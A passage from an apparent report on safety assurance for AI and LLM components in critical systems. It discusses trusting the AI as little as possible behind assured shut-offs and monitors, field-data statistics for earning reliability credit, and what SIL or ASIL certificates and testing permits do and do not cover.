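The two versions lie at opposite ends of what Bloomfield and Rushby describe as a spectrum of credit for AI. They prefer to trust AI as little as possible, which puts them near the first. They compare their approach to how engineers have long used commercial software of uncertain origin in critical systems, by surrounding it with parts they can assure. They accept that the approach at the other end has merit when done well, and invite others to study it.

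The most concrete way to earn credit is to collect field data. Six years of operation without a dangerous set-point would roughly support the original figure of 0.5 a year, and the shut-off could then drop from SIL 2 to SIL 1. Twenty similar reactors with the same frozen model could collect that much experience in about four months, if their records were independent. Full credit would take the same fleet 15 years, during which the company could not upgrade the model without reopening the safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby also cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet safer in the long run, even when some repairs are imperfect. This supports learning from service, but the other protections must prevent early faults from killing anyone.

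More reliable models may help less than their developers expect. A model that errs once in 1,000 years is safer than one that errs once in 150, but the company still needs about 300 years without a failure to show that either meets a limit of once in 100. The safer model is more likely to get through those years without failing. Improvements in speed are easier to show because engineers can measure speed quickly. Feakins and colleagues suggest that their argument could be used to assess smaller or more efficient models, and a fast enough model could resolve much of the delay branch.

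New methods are the least certain route. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, identify extensions to conventional assurance that could together "go some way" to reducing the gap with conventional systems. Their claim is modest and concerns AI-based autonomy in general.

For the plant, the cautious side has the better case, since the shut-off costs little compared with an explosion and the adviser is just as useful with it in place. The car is harder because its monitor may itself need AI to recognise a pedestrian, so a carmaker often cannot avoid giving some learned component credit. It can still give that credit to a narrow perception model, for which AMLAS works, and not to the LLM.

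### What a certificate would cover

A SIL rating for the computer that runs an LLM, or a certificate for the equipment around it, gives no assurance about the model's answers. For example, if the shut-off in the first plant case received a SIL 2 certificate, the supplier could truthfully advertise an "AI-advised reactor with SIL 2 certified protection", even though the certificate would cover only the sensors, the logic and the valve.

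Permits also have limits. XPENG's permission to test its robotaxi in Guangzhou, for example, does not certify that the driving model meets an ASIL. In their June 2026 appraisal, Feakins and colleagues mention no certified product that contains an LLM, but they were not surveying certificates, so this is only weak evidence that no such product exists.

A buyer should read the scope of any certificate before its title. The scope should identify the function, the standard, the operating conditions and the exact version of the weights, prompt and hardware. The buyer also needs to know whether the assessor examined the LLM's outputs or only the equipment that keeps hazardous outputs from causing harm. If the certificate covers only the equipment, the buyer still has to check that the equipment can do this for every hazardous output in their own car or plant.
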